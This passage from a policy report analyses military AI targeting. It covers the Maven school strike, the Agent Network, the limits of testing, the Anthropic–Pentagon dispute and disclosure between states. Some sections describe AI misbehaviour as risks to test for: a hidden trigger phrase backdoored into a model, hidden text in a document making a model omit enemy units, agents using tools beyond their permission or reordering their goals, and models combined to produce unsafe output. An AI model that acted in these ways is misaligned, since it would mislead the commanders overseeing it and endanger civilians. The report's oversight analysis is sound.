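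No public evidence shows that Maven, or a language model inside it, picked out the school or mistook it for a military building. The record would have been just as wrong without AI, and it stayed wrong for more than six years after the analyst noticed the change. Lawfare therefore blames a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but argues that such systems amplify existing failures. This is plausible in general. If one record in 1,000 were badly out of date, a staff that struck 100 targets a day would hit a wrong one about every ten days, and at 1,000 targets a day it would hit about one a day. But the general claim does not show that a slower process would have spared this school.

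The need for speed is also a weak excuse for skipping the check. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target's record with recent satellite images, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. A large military could find that many people, and it could check fixed sites such as buildings before a war starts.

To expose this kind of failure, testers would have to plant outdated records in a realistic target list and count how many the staff and the software catch together; a test of how well Maven recognises tanks would not reveal it. Planting outdated records might also have revealed that some staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its job.

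The Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike would help to settle how much the misplaced trust mattered. Lawmakers demanded on 13 July that it release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that the Pentagon had interviewed service members for an investigation that began in March but had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

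Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is a reason to examine all targeting software, but it is not evidence about what happened in Minab.

### Redefining the weapon or extending the rules

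CSIS wants the Pentagon to widen its definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that commands munitions as well as the munitions themselves, if either can choose and attack targets on its own. CSIS argues that this fits the existing directive, which defines autonomous weapons by what they do rather than what they are made of. When one program directs hundreds of drones, the drones attack targets that the program has chosen. Ukraine already uses software called Delta to coordinate about 400 types of drone, though people still make the decisions to strike.

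CSIS wants American forces to adopt such software faster and to start experimenting with autonomy in their own exercises, so its proposal is not mainly an attempt to slow adoption. The proposal's definition would exclude Maven as long as people have to approve each strike. Elsewhere in the same paper, CSIS uses a far broader definition that would include any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could cover an agent that orders fuel for bombers. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two.

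In its article on the Pentagon's definitions, Just Security prefers to keep the existing categories and clarify them. One of its examples is a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. It also does not make clear which category covers AI agents that plan and carry out actions over many steps, so Just Security asks the Pentagon to assign them to one. Clearer categories would help weapons designers, but they would not by themselves bring Maven under review.

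The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would instead keep the definition of a weapon and extend the directive to other software. Section 1524, which Representative Sara Jacobs proposed, would cover AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, these include systems for operational planning, developing targets and matching weapons to them. The Pentagon would have to set requirements for testing, training, audit records and human intervention, and sort the systems into categories with different limits.

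The practical difference shows up in what each approach would cover:

| System | Directive today | CSIS definition | House provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition that picks its own targets | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Software that picks targets and orders drones to attack without approval | Arguable | Covered | Covered |
| Software that proposes targets to an officer | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered |
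| Chatbot that summarises intelligence reports | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it materially influences a decision to use force |

The House provision fits Maven better because it depends on the software's influence, whether or not a person gives the final approval. Its weakness is that almost any tool in a headquarters might influence an attack. The categories would have to separate weather forecasts from target lists, for example, because treating them alike would waste the testers' time.

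Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the extension a "big change". He said that many specialists check one another's work in ordinary planning, whereas it is almost impossible to trace how an AI reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but expects restrictions will be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improves.

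The Senate committee's draft also covers AI used in targeting and would divide systems into two tiers by how much human judgment they need. Neither draft addresses the pace of AI-supported operations, a gap Just Security identifies across the proposals. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence, which would be useful for cases like Minab. Negotiators from the two chambers normally agree on a joint text for votes in December or January.

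Foreign Policy In Focus proposes a "civilian stop rule" that would suspend an AI system from comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. After Minab, the rule would have suspended Maven from similar strikes but left the outdated database in place. The rule would work better if it also stopped staff from using unchecked records from the same source.

### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system that goes further than Maven. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon's central AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The named contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, which supplies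 software for coordinating agents.

The department said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promised rigorous testing throughout development and fielding. Its January strategy had described a wide role for the project, in which agents would support battle management "from campaign planning through execution", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). An agent can also shape a decision without making it, for example by searching 40 intelligence feeds and selecting the three options presented to the commander.

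Other parts of the Pentagon are building agents too. A defence intelligence security official with no direct role in Agent Network told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). The official thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

### What military tests take for granted

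In August 2026 Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods could support promises like the one made for Agent Network. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 distinct test practices. They also interviewed a dozen specialists in military testing, acquisition, AI evaluation and policy. For each practice, they asked what it assumes about the system being tested. They identified eight assumptions, in four groups, and agents weaken all eight.

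| Group | What testers assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| The system can be specified | Similar actions form classes, so one sample can stand for many | Invent new actions to reach its goal |
| | Testers know the inputs in advance | Choose its own sources while running |
| | The connected tools and platforms are fixed | Gain new tools and partners after approval |
| It stays stable | Repeated trials are independent and come from the same process | Take a different path each time |
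| | Evidence holds until somebody declares a change | Change through what it remembers |
| | The goal stays the same | Reorder its own priorities |
| It can be judged from its parts | A part behaves in the whole system as it did alone | Feed its output to other agents, which interpret it |
| It can be supervised | An operator understands it and has time to step in | Act faster than anyone can follow |

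In one of five invented headquarters scenarios, an agent reassigns units across a theatre of war. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions into classes would put both under "unit reassignment" and might sample only the harmless maintenance move.

Another agent keeps a shared picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group, and chooses which radars and sonars to query. If testers change the weather to see how the agent copes, the agent may also change its sources, so the testers cannot easily tell whether the weather or the new sources caused a worse result. In a coalition headquarters, the list of approved connections goes out of date as soon as another country's system joins, bringing its own rules of engagement.

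Memory makes it difficult to keep the agent's behavior stable. When a new officer takes over the naval watch, the agent passes on its earlier guesses along with sightings and does not mark which is which. It now behaves differently from the agent that testers approved, but nothing prompts a new test because the software version has not changed. Wiping its memory would restore the tested behavior but lose the continuity that the navy wanted.

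A change in an agent's goal is even harder to detect. If one that coordinates several levels of command moves a bridge up its list of priorities, the list looks the same whether the agent responded sensibly to new intelligence or misunderstood what the commander wanted.

Testing agents separately can miss faults that appear only when they work together. In the planning scenario, three agents handle supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions and timings for the same troops. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two AI models, against less than 3% from either model alone. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it shows that a combination of models can be unsafe even when each is safe alone.

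Supervision suffers because officers have more to check when the agent produces more, and it produces the most when the fighting is most intense. A high approval rate is weak evidence that officers are checking well, because the rate rises both when the agent's proposals improve and when approval becomes a habit, a form of the automation bias seen with Patriot. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often officers reject proposals, and why.

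### Reliability over many steps

A simple calculation shows why good results on single steps can mislead. Suppose an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. Its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is 0.99ⁿ. For 20 steps:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If an agent is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it would make at least one error in about 18% of 20-step tasks and 39% of 50-step tasks. To complete 99% of 20-step tasks correctly, it would need to be right about 99.95% of the time at each step, which is one error in 2,000 steps. By the rule of three, testers would need to observe about 6,000 independent steps without an error to show that with 95% confidence.

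Real steps are rarely independent, because each one builds on the last. The share of runs without errors could range from 80%, if no run contained more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fell in the same few runs. The per-step figure may also be too optimistic, since testers often measure a step on inputs they have prepared, whereas an agent's tenth step depends on its own previous nine. On the other hand, some agents notice and repair their mistakes. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks rather than multiply the scores for single steps.

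### Narrower claims that tests can support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They think testers could support narrower claims if the necessary methods mature.

One such claim limits the agent's mission. For example, an agent might be approved only to suggest supply routes for one brigade under stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars already define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Battlefield conditions are harder to define in advance because an enemy is trying to create ones that nobody listed.

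Testers need to judge an agent's whole sequence of steps as well as its final answer. An agent could recommend a good route after consulting a database it had no permission to use, or after deleting a file. A log of each tool call lets testers check the order of actions and find irreversible ones. Other AI models can grade such logs quickly, but rewording the grading instructions can change their verdicts. In one study, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use AI graders to find runs that deserve a closer look, not to certify a system.

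A separate program can enforce some limits while the agent runs by checking each action before the agent carries it out and blocking any that breaks a rule, such as reassigning a combat unit without an officer's approval. Like the X-62A's run-time monitor, it can enforce only rules that engineers can state precisely. They can specify who must approve a move, but not everything a commander means by "protect the flank".

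Testers need to measure how much an agent's results vary between runs before they can recognise a change. They would repeat the same task many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record the range of results. If the agent succeeds in 82 of 100 runs at approval and 75 of 100 a month later, the drop could easily be chance, because two identical systems would differ by at least that much nearly a quarter of the time. A drop to 60 would almost certainly be real. An armed force could also keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and occasionally give it the same live inputs as the agent in service. If their answers increasingly differed, the memory accumulated by the agent in service would be a likely cause.

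Test evidence should have an expiry date. Approval might lapse after three months, after a new agent joins the network, or when behaviour moves outside its measured range, and a named official would be responsible for renewing it. American medical regulators can already approve a limited range of future changes to a device in advance. A similar procedure could spare testers from repeating every test after a minor update.

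Corrections also have to reach every part of the system in time. If an officer tells one agent that a building is now a school, the other agents must receive the correction and revise any plans based on the old record. This problem predates agents: in the Minab case, the analyst's 2019 note never reached the main database. Agents could spread a correction faster than people, but they could also leave the old fact in a summary or shared memory that nobody thinks to search.

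Richard and colleagues mostly inferred the weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, and did not test an agent. They used public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They also chose their interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the remedies come from early research that nobody has tried in a military headquarters. The study does not judge whether Agent Network or any other system is adequately tested.

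The largest gap concerns human supervision. Richard and colleagues explain how agents undermine it but leave the methods for measuring it to later research, partly because testers cannot tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much until they know how reliable the agent is. The Pentagon's assurance that commanders "remain in charge of every decision" depends on measuring that supervision.

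## Commercial AI models in military use: the Anthropic dispute

The language models inside Maven began as commercial products. Anthropic, an American company, built Claude as a general-purpose model, without requirements from any armed force. The maker therefore runs the first tests, sets the first limits and knows most about how the model fails. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a maker may keep such limits once the armed forces are using its model.

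### From the maker to a military network

Before releasing a new model, a maker usually tests it for dangerous abilities and for bad conduct, such as deceiving users or going beyond its instructions. Going beyond instructions would matter in a military headquarters, where an agent may be able to reach databases it has no permission to use. If the test results fall short of the company's standard, the company can hold the model back. The Preparedness Framework of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets such a condition for release. But each company chooses its own standard, and some may be lower than others.

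Other safeguards operate after release, and the military version of a model may have fewer of them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three protections on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Automatic safeguards look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Users also agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses.

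The Pentagon has used a separate version, Claude Gov, since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. A monitor on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce those two limits or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

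Refusals help explain why government customers want their own versions. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. A refusal that makes sense for an anonymous member of the public can obstruct an agency with a good reason to ask. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

The government also did its own checks. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 it approved Claude for use with sensitive unclassified data. Both checks dealt with security and did not measure how often Claude gives a wrong answer. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

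### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth made the demand general policy. His AI strategy required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services, under a heading that called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Liang took this to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

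Emil Michael negotiated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. As under secretary for research and engineering, Michael also has a vote in the first senior review of an autonomous weapon. During the talks, he learned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

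Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because he would have been compelling a company to supply a product as essential to national security after threatening to label that company a danger to it.

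Amodei refused in public on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, but said that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

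The war with Iran began the next day, and Claude was reportedly suggesting targets through Maven. Anthropic's two limits do not seem to have prevented this use, since people approved the strikes.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael emailed Amodei the following morning about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Later that week the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

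### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the other law, partly because the country was in "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September in its ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

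| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Risk that the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The department excluded Anthropic over a contract term |
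| Advance notice | The government had to give it | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

Bot Mutiny reports that the judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings are compatible on the meaning of "supply chain risk". They conflict over why the government acted. Lin pointed to the insults in the announcements and to Michael's risk memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" statements to the press as a reason for the label. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, found that the government acted because Anthropic refused to accept the contract term.

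Lin also found procedural faults that would matter in any safety review. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Michael, who was still negotiating with the company, provided a four-page assessment. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure, although the law requires it. An official in a contract dispute is poorly placed to judge how dangerous the other side is, just as a programme manager is poorly placed to judge the programme's own weapon.

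Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought the 2018 law covered deliberate subversion and deception, but not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

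For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling removes Hegseth's broader ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, for which the government conceded it had no legal basis. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling there gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

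### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. He was, however, writing about a competitor on a very bad day for Anthropic.

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the president's later AI memorandum mentions these agreements but doesn't name the companies or give the terms. Hegseth's January order covers every AI contract, so all eight companies presumably accepted "any lawful use". In February he had told Anthropic that the department's many other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. Some of those suppliers' employees evidently shared them,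 because a group from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The phrase's requirements for the model itself are less clear. A company could sign the clause and still deliver a model trained to refuse certain requests. The published announcements do not show whether the department would regard such refusals as a defect, a breach of contract or a sensible precaution.

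### Who decides and what testing shows

The government's best argument is that Anthropic lacks the authority to set limits on military use of AI. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain a defence secretary, but none of them chose Anthropic's executives. A contractual limit could also delay the military in an emergency. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed a limit. If that is accurate, an officer facing a missile attack might have had to wait for the company's permission before responding. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

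Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a milder version of the government's case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates too much uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

Anthropic's argument about weapons mainly concerns reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. He wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not mean to second-guess the department's operational expertise.

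These arguments answer different questions, and a person can accept both. Suppose testers ran Claude through 1,000 simulated engagements and it chose the wrong target in 20. The measured error rate would be 2%, and the true rate in those conditions would probably lie between about 1.2% and 3.1%. Engineers from Anthropic and the Pentagon could agree on that result but disagree about whether 2% is acceptable against a tank column in an empty desert. That decision belongs to officials who answer to the public. But their authority does not lower the error rate, and the model can still be too unreliable for a use that is lawful on paper.

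Neither side gave a measured error rate in the exchanges Lin describes. Anthropic's claim is plausible, since much narrower systems make serious mistakes, but outsiders cannot check it. The department's position did not depend on showing that Claude was ready. At the February meeting, according to an undisputed account, Hegseth raised no concern about the safety or security of Anthropic's models.

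A contract could have tied the weapons limit to evidence, for example by barring Claude from selecting targets until independent testers had measured an error rate below an agreed figure in stated conditions. Nobody would have had to call the company during a battle. The two sides would still have had to agree on the figure, but their argument would have been about something testers can measure.

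This would not work for surveillance, because Anthropic's main objection was that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A more accurate model would make that problem worse. Congress could settle it by changing the law, but until then "any lawful use" allows whatever lawmakers did not foresee. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a fault that tests could reveal.

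The Pentagon's own checks still apply when a supplier's limit is dropped. A weapon in which Claude chose the targets would need testing, legal review and, unless exempt, senior review. But these checks are weaker for language models than for most weapons. The department's operational test manual does not yet cover generative AI, and software that only proposes targets can avoid weapons review altogether. Until the Pentagon fills those gaps, a maker's warning about its own model may be some of the best evidence available.

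### NSPM-11's supplier clauses

In June 2026 President Trump made the government's position in the dispute general policy in NSPM-11, which also ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. It also forbids companies to "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

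Section 3(b) also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors. An agency may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

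Section 2(c)'s approval requirement helps stop a disgruntled company, or an intruder in its network, from changing a model in the middle of a campaign. Even a well-meant update can do harm, as the retrained munition's extra errors with tractors showed. Requiring approval gives testers a chance to find such faults before the update reaches troops.

Needing permission to change a model can also delay a repair. Suppose a maker discovers that hidden text in a captured document can make its model omit enemy units from a summary. The maker might correct its commercial service the same day, but it would need approval to correct the model on a military network. If the fault affects one summary in 1,000 and staff request 500 a day, a 30-day wait produces about 15 faulty summaries. Waiting may be better than installing an untested fix, but only if somebody warns the staff in the meantime.

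The memorandum sets no deadline for approving a fix and provides no emergency route. It also does not define "materially", and the White House's summary omits the word. Under the summary's wording, any modification would need prior approval, so if officials followed it, a maker might need permission to block a single malicious prompt. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", including recovery from malfunctions and attacks, but no public section uses the term, though the classified annex may.

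A maker that finds a serious fault in a fielded model also cannot withdraw it. If the model turned out to deceive its users, for example, under section 2(c) the maker could only warn the department and hope that officials acted. Section 3(b) could make companies reluctant to press such a warning, because "a pattern of conduct" is vague and the penalty is large. Anthropic estimated that its own designation, if fully enforced, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers.

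The Pentagon could use its contracts to remove most of this problem while keeping the protection against sabotage. The contracts could require makers to report serious faults within a day or two, and state that such reports never count towards termination. The department could then switch off the affected function or go back to an earlier version while testers examined the fix.

### Who retests an updated model

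Lin's order gives an unusually detailed public account of how cloud companies and the department vet a new version of Claude. They test its security and evaluate it independently before approving it for use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to the department's feedback. The account comes from an Anthropic executive, but the government did not contest it and relied on it in its own arguments. It does not include the scores a model needs to pass or identify the office responsible.

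Once installed on these systems, a Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down remotely. Updating it means replacing it with a newly trained model. The department therefore already controlled updates to Claude before NSPM-11 required such control. The memorandum would change more for a model that runs on its maker's own servers, where the maker could otherwise replace it overnight.

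The government's account of the danger changed as these facts came out. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later his declaration discussed only the risk from updates. Katsas's majority found that risk sufficient. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the majority wrote that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Lin answered the same concern by saying that the department decides when to install a new version and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted fault.

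The department has a better case on the technical point than Lin's ruling suggests, because ordinary evaluations are poor at finding faults that somebody has hidden on purpose. If evaluators tried 3,000 representative prompts without a failure, they could use the rule of three to put the failure rate on similar prompts below about 0.1%. But a saboteur could train the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a rare phrase, which would almost certainly not be among the 3,000.

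The same is true of every other supplier's language model. The government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the Washington hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her description would also fit any language model that replaces Claude. The department can reduce the risk with any supplier's model by searching each new version for hidden triggers and running it alongside the old one.

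Switching suppliers is a much bigger change than updating a model. Engineers have written prompts, filters and connections to suit one model's behavior, and another model may respond to them differently. The drone boats of 2025 apparently failed at such a connection, between two companies' software. Katsas's majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. Testers will need much of that inquiry anyway, because they cannot check a replacement until they know where Claude was used and what it did.

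## Openness between states about tests and new capabilities

Anthropic's lawsuit made public how the Pentagon vets new versions of Claude. But no court can order one state to show another how it tests its weapons, so states mostly learn about each other's tests from what they choose to publish. Each state must then decide how much it can reveal to reassure a rival without helping that rival defeat its weapons.

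### The model practices of 2024

In December 2024 a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts finished a list of 22 practices for testing military AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) describes nearly two years of "track 2" talks, which are discussions between people who do not represent their governments. Earlier meetings in the series also included former officials and participants from Russia. CNAS identifies the drafters by nationality, not by name. The list is not binding, but it shows that experts from rival countries can agree on how to test such systems.

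*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) begins with design. Developers should plan for testing from the start and choose test methods according to how far engineers can interpret the system. They should also make sure the tests will produce what lawyers need for a legal review.

Test data should come from conditions as close as possible to those in which troops will use the system. Real data may be scarce because armies get few chances to film enemy targets and the enemy tries to prevent it. An army usually has plenty of pictures of its own tanks and few of its rival's, but a targeting network needs more of the rival's. Synthetic data may have to fill the gap.

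The practices on testing call for trials under harsh, real-world conditions, including rare cases, and for checks that the system can return to a safe mode. Test plans should state how much of the testing will depend on simulation and how testers will validate the simulation. One practice covers generative AI, which the Pentagon's operational test manual of the same month leaves out. This practice requires errors in weapon control and critical decision support to stay within "negligible limits", but it gives no figures and the testers must specify the limits.

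Testers should also check whether operators can supervise the system under operational conditions, so that the cycle from observing a target to acting on it stays under "complete control". This standard is stricter than the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably not meet it.

Before a system is fielded, testers should examine the whole system together with the platforms it connects to, and independent "red teams" should challenge the reasoning behind its design. The document also calls for further tests before every move to a different operational environment. A brigade that took the hypothetical loitering munition from farmland to mountains would need new tests first, even if neither the munition nor its network had changed.

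Once the system is in use, its owners should keep checking that it meets its performance goals. They should take special care if it goes on learning, because it can then enter states that nobody has tested. The drafters also want governments to consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" in exercises or operations. The standards could settle:

- which incidents require an investigation, and whether it can extend beyond the country concerned
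- who may see classified information about the system
- what repairs must follow
- how much to publish.

The first item would be the hardest to agree on. The two drone boat accidents of 2025 killed nobody, so a standard that counted only deaths would have let the US Navy stay silent about both. Yet a boat accelerating on its own while under tow is a warning to any navy that buys similar ones. The failure repository in the Senate's draft defence act would also record near misses, but only American ones.

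Under the practice on publication, states would release parts of their test processes where national security allows. The examples given include documentation standards, criteria for how rigorous a test must be and for judging how severe an accident could be, and legal review procedures, but no test results.

### Four kinds of disclosure

A state can disclose its rules, its test methods, its test results, or the existence and limits of a capability.

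| Disclosure | What a rival learns | Reassurance | Can the rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Who approves weapons, and on what conditions | Modest | It can read the text, but sees compliance only where auditors, courts or legislators report on it |
| Test methods | How testers look for faults, and which kinds they may miss | Moderate | Its engineers can try the methods, but cannot see how often the state uses them |
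| Test results | Where a weapon fails | High, if the results are complete | Hardly, without the weapon and the raw data |
| Existence or limits of a capability | What it must prepare for, or need not fear | Potentially the highest | A demonstration can prove that a capability exists, but proving its absence is nearly impossible |

The United States publishes much about its rules. A Chinese officer can learn from a Congressional Research Service primer (2026) when the Pentagon must retest an autonomous weapon, and from GAO's findings where Pentagon AI projects fell short. Such criticism makes the published rules more believable, because a government that only wanted to impress its rivals would not let its auditor publish its failures.

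Publishing test methods reveals a little more. The Department of Defense cleared its 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems for unlimited distribution, including the parts on its methods' limits. A rival could use the guidebook to make its own weapons more reliable. Its munitions would then destroy more American tanks, but they would also be less likely to hit a neutral ship and start a wider war.

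Publishing test results carries the greatest military risk. Maven's early score for recognising tanks fell to 30% in snow. If an enemy believed that figure, it would move its tanks in winter. Accurate results can also mislead. Suppose a weapon fails in 2% of trials, and its owner runs ten separate series of 100 trials. Any one series has about a 13% chance of having no failures, but the chance that at least one of the ten has none is 76%. A state that published only its best series could usually show a perfect record. Announcing every series in advance would prevent this, unless the state ran others in secret.

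Limits on a capability are the hardest to prove. If US officials promised that the hypothetical munition would attack only vehicles a soldier had picked out, a rival inspecting the drone would find the same camera and warhead as in a version that chose its own targets.

### Fear of a rival's AI

A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe. They respond in kind, and everyone may end up worse off. With military AI, one such step is to shorten testing. A ministry that expects its rival to field drone swarms next year may prefer an unreliable swarm now to a reliable one in three years. In NSPM-11, the White House argued similarly against bureaucratic delay.

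Whether disclosure would help depends on what each state could gain by rushing. Suppose two states must each decide whether to test a new weapon fully or rush it into service. The invented scores below rate each outcome for the first state, and the rival's scores mirror them.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| State tests | 4 | 0 |
| State rushes | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both test, because neither then has to live beside the other's unreliable weapons. But a state that tests alone may have nothing to fight with. If *p* is the probability that the rival will test, the state should test when:

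4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and so *p* > 2/3

A state that thinks its rival is as likely to rush military AI into use as to test it first will rush its own. If disclosure convinced the state that its rival was 70% likely to test, it would test too, even without a treaty.

Suppose that rushing against a rival that tests is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a year's lead would be enough to seize an island. Rushing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so reassurance doesn't change the decision. Disclosure could even make things worse, since a state that announced a two-year test programme would tell its rival how long the lead would last.

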